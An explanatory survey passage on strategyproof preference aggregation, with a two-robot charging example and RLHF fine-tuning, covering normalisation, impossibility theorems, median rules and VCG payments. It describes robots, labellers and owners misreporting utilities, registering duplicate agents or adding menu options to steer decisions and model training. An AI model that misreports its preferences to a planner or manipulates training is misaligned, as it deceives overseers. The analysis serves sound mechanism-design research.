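If these are the only reports available, the robots face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by burying S2 whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if both had reported honestly.

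An owner can also gain without misreporting any utility. Normalisation gives each agent equal weight, so A's owner can double their weight by registering two identical robots. With rewards normalised by range, S1 then beats S2 by 2.11 to 1.87. The plain sum has the same weakness, and a planner can deal with it only by limiting each owner's total weight.

### When variance normalisation rewards honesty

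Variance normalisation is nevertheless reputed to be strategyproof if all the agents assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. In his post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the three philosophers, recalls a similar result by Cotton-Barratt, that the method resists distortion in certain circumstances if an agent does not know what the others want. Armstrong adds that he did not fully understand this result.

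The voting-power argument suggests why it might hold. Suppose an agent with true utility $u$ reports $v$, and the planner has scaled $v$ to a standard deviation of 1. The agent has a tiny weight in a large group. It thinks that the two leading outcomes are equally likely to be any pair, and that a narrow lead for either is equally likely. The chance that its report moves the group from $y$ to $x$ is proportional to $v(x) - v(y)$, and the move is worth $u(x) - u(y)$. Adding up over all pairs gives

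$$\sum_{x<y} (u(x) - u(y))(v(x) - v(y)) = n^2\, \mathrm{Cov}(u, v),$$

where the sum counts each pair once and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together. For a fixed standard deviation of $v$, the covariance is highest when $v = au + b$ with $a$ positive. That is an honest report.

Under range normalisation, the same agent would exaggerate. The planner limits $v$ to values between 0 and 1, so the covariance is highest when the agent gives 1 to every outcome above its average and 0 to every outcome below. This turns the rule into approval voting, in which voters mark each option as acceptable or not. A would report 1, 1, 0 and 0, and B would report 0, 1, 1 and 0. S2 would win with a total of 2, because an agent that doesn't know which outcomes are likely to win has no reason to give its second choice a low score.

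So the claim about variance requires two conditions besides shared beliefs. Each agent's influence must be small, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible contests must match those the planner used to calculate the variance. Neither condition holds at the charging station. A supplies half of the total, and if it knows B's utilities, it also knows that S2 is the schedule it has to beat.

A common objection from voting theory is that real voters have widely different expectations, whereas the planner can use only one set of probabilities. On this view, tactical reports under variance normalisation could do more damage than approval voting does, and the quality of the final choice matters more than resistance to lies. This is a good reason not to prefer variance normalisation on grounds of honesty alone, although range normalisation shows no advantage in the table above when the robots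 know each other's utilities. Armstrong notes that every method that normalises each agent separately leaves some situations in which an agent gains by lying.

### Dependence on the menu

Suppose the planner's list also includes a fifth schedule, S5, under which B breaks down. S5 is worth 0 to A and −9 to B. Nobody would choose S5, because S4 is as good for A and better for B. But adding S5 increases B's range of rewards from 9 to 18, while A's stays at 10.

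| Schedule | A by range | B by range | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| S2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| S3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| S4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S1 now wins. The gap between S1 and S2 has shrunk from 0.56 to 0.28 of B's range, so B's objection to S1 counts for half as much. Variance normalisation also switches the winner to S1, by 2.68 to 2.48. Every utility in the table is true, so A's owner can gain without misreporting anything, by thinking of outcomes that would be disastrous for B and getting them added to the list.

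The planner could remove S5 by deleting dominated outcomes before normalising. But if S5 were worth 10.1 to A, no outcome would dominate it, and S1 would still win. Requiring every outcome to leave both robots at or above their fallback would exclude S5 in either version, but the rule then depends on a fallback that the robots can misreport.

Variance normalisation also depends on how finely the list divides the outcomes. Suppose S3 and S4 could each start at any of four times, and neither robot cares which. Listing every version separately gives ten entries. Most are now versions of S3 or S4, which differ greatly in value for B and hardly at all for A, so B's standard deviation rises to 4.20, A's falls to 3.16, and S1 beats S2 by 3.40 to 3.33. The range stays the same however many versions are listed. Armstrong considers this sensitivity a serious fault in variance normalisation, since a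 planner cannot simply leave out details that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. He concludes that range normalisation, which he had thought the crudest method, has the best formal properties.

### Normalising once for many decisions

A planner who makes many decisions can normalise separately for each one, or once for all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these the narrow and the broad approach. With only two outcomes, the narrow approach loses all information about strength of preference. If the choice is between S1 and S2, A's utilities become 1 and 0, B's become 0 and 1, and the schedules tie, even if A has a thousand times as much at stake.

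With more agents, narrow normalisation over two outcomes is majority voting, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one robot ranks three schedules S1, S2, S3 from best to worst, a second ranks them S2, S3, S1, and a third ranks them S3, S1, S2, then two-to-one majorities prefer S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 to S1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind produces such cycles.

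A series of narrow decisions can also leave everyone worse off. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation, among other approaches, sometimes recommends a sequence of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. The robots can show how this might happen. In the morning they choose between three plans:

| Plan | Utility of A | Utility of B | Sum by range |
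|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| R | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The planner picks Q, although A has much more at stake. In the evening they face the same choice with the roles reversed, and the planner picks Q again. Each robot ends the day with a total of 1, whereas choosing P both times would have given each 10. Narrow variance normalisation also picks Q twice. Under the broad approach, A's range is 15 in the morning and 1 in the evening, and B's is the reverse, so both average 8. If the planner divides each robot's rewards by 8 both times, it picks P on both occasions.

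Unavailable outcomes can also provide useful information. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) discusses a case devised by the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer option $x$, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only option $y$ would cure. If a planner normalises over $x$ and $y$ alone, $x$ wins by 4 to 1. If the planner also includes, for each of the four healthy children, an imaginary outcome in which that child dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of that child's range, and $y$ wins.

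Peitler and Schlag derive both approaches from axioms. They require that the group maximise expected utility, respect the strong Pareto principle and treat agents anonymously. They then add two conditions. Their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of a menu to ignore preferences about outcomes outside it. Menu independence requires that removing an outcome from the menu leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. No rule satisfies all five conditions. If we weaken menu independence so that removing an outcome may matter only when some agent likes it more or less than everything that remains, range normalisation over the menu is the only rule left. Removing S5 may then change the ranking, since B likes it less than any other schedule. Weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives in a similar way leads to range normalisation over all possible outcomes,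 the rule that Dhillon and Mertens had derived from other axioms. With two agents, the theorems need at least eight possible outcomes, so they don't apply to a world with only four schedules.

The broad approach removes the incentive to add disastrous options to the current choice, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise a rival theory in which the planner picks the relevant outcomes, because the planner could then justify nearly any decision. A similar worry applies to robots, because almost any accident is possible, and under range normalisation one huge penalty would make a robot's ordinary preferences count for very little. Variance normalisation can reduce this effect by giving unlikely outcomes little weight, but the planner must then estimate their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad methods are much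 harder to use, but defend them as an account of which decision is correct. They leave open what procedure a real decision-maker should follow.

### What a normalised sum guarantees

Researchers who study voting and resource allocation by computer often assume normalised utilities without much discussion. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects their reasons. Normalisation makes the sum and the minimum independent of scale, gives each voter an equal say, and blocks the crudest manipulation, in which the agent that reports the highest values for all items gets everything. It also suits anyone who cares how much of its best possible result each agent achieves. Aziz also gives a technical reason, calling it somewhat self-serving. Without a limit on utilities, researchers could hardly ever prove that a rule comes close to the best possible sum.

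Aziz then shows that such a proof has value even for someone who rejects all comparisons between agents. Let $\alpha$ be a number between 0 and 1. An outcome $x$ is $\alpha$-Pareto optimal if there is no outcome $y$ for which

$$\alpha\, u_i(y) \ge u_i(x) \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ and } \alpha\, u_i(y) > u_i(x) \text{ for at least one.}$$

$\alpha$-Pareto optimality is ordinary Pareto optimality when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 0.5$, it means that no alternative gives every agent at least twice as much and some agent more than twice as much. Aziz proves that an outcome whose normalised sum is at least $\alpha$ times the highest is $\alpha$-Pareto optimal under any scaling of the utilities.

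The proof is by contradiction. Take positive utilities, normalise them, and let $M$ be the highest possible sum. Suppose $x$ has a sum of at least $\alpha M$ but is not $\alpha$-Pareto optimal. Then there is an outcome $y$ that satisfies the conditions above, and adding them up over all agents gives

$$\alpha \sum_i \hat u_i(y) > \sum_i \hat u_i(x) \ge \alpha M.$$

For a positive $\alpha$, the sum for $y$ would have to be greater than $M$, which is impossible. (The case $\alpha = 0$ needs no proof.) Multiplying any agent's utilities by a positive number scales both sides of that agent's condition by the same factor, so the result also holds for the original utilities, whatever their scale.

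Suppose a sixth schedule gave each robot 5.5. Its normalised sum would be 1.16, which is 11/12 of S2's 1.27. The theorem therefore guarantees that no schedule gives both robots more than 12/11 times what the sixth schedule gives them. S2 gives each of them exactly 12/11 times as much, so the guarantee can't be any stronger.

The guarantee concerns waste, not fairness. S1 is fully Pareto optimal even though it has only 88% of the best normalised sum. Any outcome that one agent strictly prefers to all others is also Pareto optimal. Because the guarantee is based on ratios, it also depends on each robot's zero point. Aziz notes that maximising a normalised sum is incompatible with resource monotonicity, the requirement that no agent should lose when there is more to share.

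### Rival moral theories inside one agent

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) brought variance normalisation into reinforcement learning. Ecoffet and Lehman trained a single agent on several reward functions, each representing a moral theory. Each theory had a credence, the probability that the designer assigns to its being right. Adding up the rewards, weighted by credence, led to the usual problem of scale, because multiplying one theory's penalty by ten changed the agent's behaviour.

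Their first solution gives each theory a budget of votes that must last for the whole run. At every step, each theory uses up part of its budget by casting votes for or against each action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn to vote by competing with one another. Ecoffet and Lehman call this Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium, and it is unrelated to the Nash product.

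The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent reaches a switch, which diverts it towards one other person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so it assigns $-X$ to doing nothing and −1 to switching. The other theory, a simple deontology, counts only harm that the agent causes, so it assigns 0 to doing nothing and −1 to switching. In training, $X$ varied between 1 and 10.

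Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won for every value of $X$. Ecoffet and Lehman call this failure stakes insensitivity. It arises because a theory that faces only one decision has no reason to save its budget, so it spends all of it even when little is at stake for it. When each run contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were not known in advance, the theories saved some of their budget in unimportant cases, and the failure became less severe.

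In a second experiment, the agent could push a large man onto the track, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people.

| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −$X$ |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent never chose to divert the trolley, apart from small errors in training. The theory with the higher credence could always get its preferred option, a failure that Ecoffet and Lehman call "no compromise". When the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley, so the failure comes partly from tactical voting against a known opponent.

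Their second solution, variance voting, involves no tactics. The program calculates each theory's expected return for every action under the agent's current policy, divides these returns by that theory's standard deviation, weights the results by credence and adds them up. For $X = 5$ the two theories in the table have the same standard deviation, so with equal credences, adding the columns is enough to rank the actions. The totals are −5, −3 and −5, and the agent therefore diverts the trolley. In the experiments, agents using variance voting chose this compromise whenever the credences were fairly close.

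It also responded to the stakes, because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent may meet. This is a broad method, whereas narrow normalisation over two actions ignores the stakes. In a simplified calculation with a single decision and $X$ spread evenly from 1 to 10, the standard deviation is about 2.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one. At equal credences, the agent then uses the switch only if $X$ is above about 6.2.

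The two solutions are closely related. Suppose the squares of each theory's votes can add up to no more than a fixed limit, and its votes must be a linear function of its true preferences. If A's limit were 4 for the four schedules, the strongest votes it could cast would be its $z$-scores: 1.43, 0.43, −0.81 and −1.06. Ecoffet and Lehman prove the general version of this result for a fixed sequence of situations.

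Variance voting has the usual problem of depending on which options are available. In one experiment the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the other. Neither theory ever favoured it, but it stretched the utilitarian theory's scale much more than the other's, and the agent became less likely to use the switch. In the simplified calculation with ten people on the track, the credence the utilitarian theory needs to prevail rises from 37% to 78%. Nash voting was unaffected. Removing doomsday from the options would solve the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favoured doomsday would put it back, even with a tiny credence.

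Learning adds another difficulty, because the variances depend on which situations the agent meets, and these depend on its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two theories where, after the agent follows either theory in a first decision, it faces a second decision with more at stake for that theory than for the other. This raises the theory's variance and lowers its weight, so the agent follows the other theory the next time, and the policy switches back and forth forever. They suggest choosing at random between the two policies, but did not test this.

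The evidence is illustrative. Each result comes from a single training run, and where training was unstable, the researchers chose the picture they judged most representative of the equilibrium. The method also relies on an advantage that a planner at the charging station lacks. Both theories belong to the same designer, whose program calculates their preferences directly, so the compromise can't be ranked falsely low on behalf of either theory.

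## What it costs to make honesty the best policy

Nash social welfare, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and a normalised sum all resist changes of scale, but A can still win S1 under each of them by reporting a falsely low reward for the compromise. To prevent this too, the planner needs a strategyproof rule, under which no false list of rewards can benefit the agent who submits it, whatever the others report. Very few rules are strategyproof. It is a harder condition to meet than ignoring scale, which only requires a rule to treat 10, 6, 1 and 0 like 100, 60, 10 and 0.

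### The impossibility theorems

A's menu is the list of schedules that A could obtain by changing its own report while B's report stays fixed. A rule is strategyproof only if it always gives A its favourite schedule from this menu, because otherwise A would misreport to get it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from earlier work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg and applies it to the training of AI models.

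Nash social welfare fails the test. If B is honest, A can get S2 by telling the truth, S1 by reporting (10, 0, 0, 0), and S3 by reporting (0, 0, 10, 0). All three schedules are on A's menu, yet an honest A gets S2 instead of its favourite, S1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the normalised sums fail in the same way.

A's favourite on a menu of schedules depends only on A's ranking. A strategyproof rule that picks one schedule without using chance can therefore use only the order of A's utilities, and must ignore, for example, how close S2's utility is to S1's. So a theorem about rankings also covers rules that take utilities as input.

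Allan Gibbard proved that theorem in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. In the form given by Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, every strategyproof and Pareto-optimal rule is a dictatorship. The theorem assumes at least three possible outcomes, agents who may have any ranking of them, and a rule that never leaves the choice to chance. (With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof.)

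For two robots the proof is short. Leave out S4, and suppose that A ranks the schedules S1, S2, S3.

1. Let B rank them S2, S1, S3. Pareto optimality excludes S3, so the rule picks S1 or S2. Suppose it picks S1.
2. Now let B rank them S2, S3, S1. The rule cannot pick S2, because B could then have obtained S2 in step 1 by reporting this ranking. It cannot pick S3 either, because both robots prefer S2. So it picks S1, B's last choice.
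3. No other report by B can change the result, or B would have a reason to lie in step 2. A therefore gets S1 whatever B reports.

If the rule had picked S2 in step 1, the same argument with the robots' roles swapped would show that B can impose S2. Repeating the argument for other pairs of schedules shows that one robot always gets its way.

Gibbard extended the result in 1977 to rules that use chance. A rule respects unanimity if it picks an outcome for certain whenever every agent ranks it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) restates the theorem: a rule that respects unanimity is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship, which draws one agent, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that agent's favourite. The theorem again assumes at least three outcomes and allows every ranking without ties.

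Dropping unanimity allows more rules. Gibbard's general theorem describes them as mixtures of two kinds. The first kind depends on a single agent's report, and *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) calls these rules unilateral. The second kind, known as duples, can choose only between two fixed outcomes.

Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that asking for utilities instead of rankings does not give the planner a better strategyproof rule if the rule must respect unanimity. A rule that violates unanimity can use the strength of A's preferences. For example, the planner could let A choose between S2 for certain and a coin toss between S1 and S3. A would pick S2, since 6 is more than 5.5, and has no reason to lie. But this rule would not pick S1 for certain even if both robots liked S1 best. Brandl summarises Hylland's result, for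 preferences that may include ties, as leaving only "weak random dictatorships" among the reasonable strategyproof rules. Brandl also proves that, when ties are allowed, no version of the equal-chance random dictatorship is both efficient and strategyproof.

None of these theorems involves a common unit. Even if the planner knew exactly how many units of B's utility equal one of A's, A could still misreport where S2 falls between S4 and S1. Removing scale from the calculation therefore does not help.

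### The price at the charging station

If the planner draws one of the two robots with equal probability and lets it choose, the outcome is S1 or S3, with an expected utility of 5.5 for A and 5 for B. S2 would give each of them 6, but it is never chosen because it is neither robot's favourite. No other odds would give both robots 6 either. If the planner draws A with probability $p$, the expected utilities are $1 + 9p$ for A and $9 - 8p$ for B, so A reaches 6 only if $p$ is at least 5/9, and B only if $p$ is at most 3/8.

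A planner can do slightly better by giving up unanimity. Suppose the planner draws two of the four schedules at random, lets the robots vote between them and tosses a coin if they disagree. Each robot always does best by voting honestly, and S1, S2 and S3 each win with probability 1/3. A's expected utility is then 5.67 and B's is 5.33, both higher than under the random dictatorship. But if both robots liked S1 best, this rule would pick it only half the time.

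The loss can grow with the number of agents. Suppose ten robots each have a favourite schedule that is worth 10 to that robot and nothing to the others, and a shared compromise is worth 9 to every robot. The compromise gives a total of 90, but a random dictatorship always picks one robot's favourite, which gives a total of 10.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in their model, which measures a person's welfare relative to a system that answers at random, so welfare can be negative. The worst cases arise when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority leans weakly the other way. The draw then usually favours the majority, and the few lose a great deal.

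They also calculated the loss for real preferences in four areas: allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems, and choosing between answers from language models. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best total. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength, so it mattered less whose favourite won. These results are encouraging for strategyproofness in such areas, but they don't apply to the charging station, where the robots want opposite things.

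### Labellers who steer a model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the same conflict in RLHF, where the agents are the people whose comparisons train a model. Each of $k$ labellers compares $n$ pairs of options, and their answers are random as in the Bradley–Terry model. A labeller's reward for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, such as an answer's length and politeness. The developer knows the features but has to learn the weights. A labeller lies by answering as if their weights were different, to steer the final policy towards what they want. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward.

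Labellers can provably manipulate two existing methods, MaxMin-RLHF and the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximises the sum of rewards. Each proof is a small example with two labellers and plenty of data. In the example for the sum, option $a$ has feature values (0.5, 0.5) and option $b$ has (0.75, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. If both answer honestly, $a$ wins with a total of 1 against 0.75 for $b$, and labeller 1 gets 0.5. If labeller 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, it appears to get nothing from $a$. The total for $a$ falls to 0.5, so $b$ wins and labeller 1 gets 0.75.

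In the example for MaxMin-RLHF, the second labeller instead gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The lowest reward is 0.5 under $a$ and 0.375 under $b$, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses $a$ when both labellers answer honestly. After the same lie, the lowest reward under $a$ falls to 0 and MaxMin-RLHF chooses $b$. In both examples, labeller 1 understates the value of the compromise, as A does at the charging station.

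A single labeller can also ruin the outcome for everyone else, by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Here is a numerical version of the proof, with eleven labellers:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option $a$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Option $b$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| True weights of labeller 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True weights of each of the other ten | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
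| Reported weights of labeller 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With honest reports, $a$ wins with a total of 0.99 against 0.1 for $b$. Labeller 1's false report raises the total for $b$ to 0.995, just enough to win. The true total then falls from 0.99 to 0.1, while labeller 1 gains only 0.1. Making the second feature of $b$ smaller can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

Labeller 1's true and reported weights have the same overall size, so it does not inflate its scale in this example. The lie succeeds partly because the other labellers' weights are so small. If the developer first rescaled every labeller's weights to size 1, $a$ would win by 9.9 to 0.995 despite the lie. But rescaling would not make the method strategyproof, for the same reason that normalisation does not protect S2.

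The paper's main negative result is that every strategyproof method, however much data it has, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For methods that don't use chance, the proof turns a training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each labeller's reward is 1 for its first choice, almost 1 for its second and almost nothing for the rest. If a dictator's first choice is everyone else's last, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first, the dictatorship produces a total of about 1 when almost $k$ was available. A method that only considers two fixed options does no better, because everyone may dislike both.

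For methods that use chance, the proof gives each labeller a different first choice and all of them the same second choice. A random dictatorship again produces a total of about 1 instead of almost $k$. The printed proof has a gap because it treats every rule that uses only one labeller's preferences as a dictatorship. A rule could instead draw a labeller at random and toss a coin between that labeller's first two choices. This rule is strategyproof and would select the shared option half the time. It also fails if each labeller ranks two options that are no one else's favourites ahead of the shared one.

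The bound describes the worst case, and the loss in a particular problem may be much smaller. With two robots, the bound allows a loss of up to half the total, but the random dictatorship at the charging station achieves 10.5 out of 12.

### Median rules

The impossibility theorems assume that agents may rank the options in any order. If the planner knows that some rankings cannot occur, better rules become possible. Suppose three robots share a room, and their batteries work best at 16, 19 and 25 degrees. Each robot prefers temperatures closer to its own ideal. If the planner sets the temperature to the average of the three reports, honest reports lead to 20 degrees. The third robot can then get 25 by reporting 40. If the planner uses the median instead, honest reports lead to 19 degrees, and a report of 40 changes nothing. The third robot could move the median only by reporting less than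 19, which would make the room colder. Hervé Moulin studied rules of this kind in 1980.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in three steps:

1. From each labeller's comparisons, estimate the labeller's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature separately, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the policy with the highest return under the least favourable medians that the margins allow.

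The method also assumes that the developer can raise or lower the average amount of each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on whether that feature's median weight is positive or negative. Suppose a labeller likes politeness but the median weight for it is negative. Exaggerating the weight doesn't change the median, and claiming to dislike politeness can only lower it. If the labellers could report their weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof.

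Because the method has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, it is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, labeller $i$ can gain by lying at most an amount of the order

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the labeller's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. If the labellers are honest, average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

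$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on how well the data cover the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, so the number of comparisons per labeller has to grow faster than $k^2$. The same bound holds if the labellers follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. The paper also extends the results from single choices to sequences of decisions.

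The welfare guarantee relies on the claim that the median of many labellers' weights approaches their average. This is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 0.9. The average is 0.3 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are, so the method will minimise a feature that the utilitarian sum would maximise. The median resists exaggeration because it does not reflect how strongly people feel, even when their strong feelings are sincere.

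The assumption that a planner can set each feature independently fails at the charging station. If the features are A's access to the charger and B's access, the planner would give both robots full access, and there would be nothing to negotiate. The assumption suits cases where agents disagree about whether a feature is good, but not where they compete for a limited resource.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid competition between features by holding a separate vote on every question the model might face. Each person's vote is the answer they prefer, so they cannot exaggerate, and any counting method in which a vote never counts against the person who cast it is strategyproof. Letting a randomly drawn person decide each question has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship. A single model can reproduce that effect, or in limiting cases come as close to it as desired, by giving its answers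 with suitable probabilities, without storing a separate model for each person.

Ordinary RLHF, which pools all the comparisons without recording who made them, belongs to this family if the training questions resemble those the model receives in use and every labeller always picks the answer they prefer. This is consistent with the results on MaxMin-RLHF and the sum, because those methods estimate how strongly each labeller feels, while pooling counts each comparison as one vote. But if honest labellers are inconsistent, pooling also rewards a form of inflation, because someone who would honestly pick an answer 73% of the time gains by picking it every time.

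Most of these results also apply when the labellers are artificial agents, because the theorems are about the reports, whoever submits them. If a robot can submit its weights directly, they don't need to be estimated. But the median's welfare guarantee holds only when there are many agents, and the planner at the charging station has two. An owner could also shift the median by registering extra copies of a robot.

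A strategyproof rule also gives owners no reason to train robots on distorted reward functions, and robots no reason to rewrite their own, because the planner reacts to the numbers in the same way wherever they come from.

### Paying for influence

Payments can make honesty the best policy without giving up S2. The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. The planner picks the outcome with the largest reported total and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others.

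Without A, the planner would pick S3, which is worth 9 to B. If A is honest, the planner picks S2, which is worth 6 to B, so A pays 3 and keeps a net utility of 3. If A inflates its utilities tenfold, the planner picks S1, B gets 1, and A pays 8.

| Schedule | Utility of A | Payment by A | Net utility of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| S2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A does best with S2 and can get it by being honest. For any schedule $x$, A's net utility is

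$$u_A(x) - \bigl(9 - u_B(x)\bigr) = u_A(x) + u_B(x) - 9.$$

A cannot change the 9, so it wants the planner to maximise the true sum, which an honest report achieves. The same holds if B lies, with B's reported utilities in place of the true ones. Understating its utility for S2 does not help A either, because that also leads to S1.

The payments leave both robots worse off than they could expect to be under the random dictatorship, where nobody pays. B pays 4, because A would get 10 without B but gets 6 under S2. After payments, A has 3 and B has 2, compared with an expected 5.5 and 5 under the random dictatorship. The planner collects 7 in total and can return some of it only if each robot's refund does not depend on that robot's own report, since the robot would otherwise have a reason to influence the refund.

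VCG also fails when agents cooperate. Suppose A's owner registers two copies of A, and each reports 100, 60, 10 and 0. The planner picks S1, and would still pick it if either copy were absent, so neither copy pays anything.

VCG subtracts a payment from each agent's utility, which makes sense only if the agent values the payment in the same unit. If the planner charges tokens that A has no use for, A can inflate its utilities as freely as under the plain sum. If the planner charges euros, each robot has to report its utilities in euros, so money becomes the common unit that VCG needs. Rich owners then have the same advantage as when the planner adds up euros.

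### Payments for training language models

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply VCG to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

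Sun and colleagues assume that no reward is negative and that each group's rewards either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. This normalisation stops a group from inflating its rewards, but reporting a larger group size has the same effect. A group can also misreport its preferences. If its true reward for its least favourite answer is positive, it gains by reporting a lower one, whatever the other groups do. Without payments, honesty is the best policy only in unusual cases, such as when a group is indifferent between all answers.

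The payment rule charges each group for the loss it causes the others, with the penalty counted in that loss. Each group then always does best by reporting its rewards and size honestly, and an honest group never pays more than the outcome is worth to it. If the reward models have errors of up to $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards. For a broad class of training methods, any other payments that make honesty best and are never negative must be at least as high.

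This approach requires the objective to be a sum. As Sun and colleagues note, it does not apply to Nash social welfare, which is a product, or to the maximin objective of MaxMin-RLHF, which is a minimum, because neither can be separated into a part for one group and a part for the others. So a planner who chose Nash social welfare because it requires no common unit cannot simply add these payments.

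Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation, since the company must work out which model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. One shortcut is to compare only the versions saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Another is to stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the company to pay some groups.

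The experiments used Llama-2 7B, with two simulated groups that disagreed about harmlessness and humour in one task, and about the quality and faithfulness of summaries in the other. To save computation, the researchers chose the best model from a limited set of mixtures instead of training a new one for every report. A group got a model it valued more when it exaggerated its size or reported rewards more opposed to the other group's. With payments, honesty gave the highest net utility in every case. The researchers tried only these two kinds of lie, so the general claim depends on the proof.

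A group may not be able to state its rewards as numbers. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) estimated each agent's costs from its choices between pairs of allocations and used the estimates to calculate VCG payments. After $K$ comparisons, the most an agent can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. They simulated households that reduce their electricity use when the grid is short of power. If the grid operator paid households their estimated costs, a household could gain up to 0.22 by exaggerating. With VCG payments and 1,000 comparisons, the largest gain was 0.03.

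Choices between allocations do not show the size of an agent's costs unless the planner knows how noisy the choices are, and the main results assume that it does. In an appendix, Landolt and colleagues suggest offering the agent the same allocation with two different payments. If the agent takes the higher payment with probability $P$ and the difference is $\Delta p$, its consistency is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta p} \log \frac{P}{1 - P}.$$

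An agent that picks the better-paid option 95% of the time when the difference is one euro has a $\beta$ of about 2.9. Dividing the estimated costs by 2.9 converts them into euros. This solves the earlier problem of scale caused by choice noise, but only because the agent cares about money. A program that always takes the higher payment has no finite $\beta$, so the planner would have to ask it how many euros it would need to accept S2 instead of S1.

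Other schemes reward honesty over time. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform repeatedly collects comparisons, and its rule counts as truthful if honest workers gain more influence or payment than dishonest ones over the whole period. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a related scheme that gives more weight to labellers who prove accurate. Accuracy is a reasonable standard when people are judging the same thing, but A and B can both be accurate and still want different schedules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also covers peer-prediction methods, which pay people for honest opinions when nobody can observe the right answer. These methods usually rely on statistical links between people's honest answers, which may not exist for two robots with unrelated jobs.

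### Inspecting the agent

A planner who can read A's utilities directly does not need A to report them, so the rule does not need to be strategyproof. This is hardly possible with people, but an auditor may be able to inspect an artificial agent's reward function and training records. That could supply some of the extra information that, as Shilov and colleagues point out, certain criteria need.

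Inspection works best when an agent reports too low a value for the compromise. If A reports 10, 0, 0 and 0, an auditor can run A's policy under S2, add up the rewards and get 6 instead of the reported 0. The planner could then safely use Nash social welfare, which picks S2 when the agents report honestly. The auditor would also have to check the fallback.

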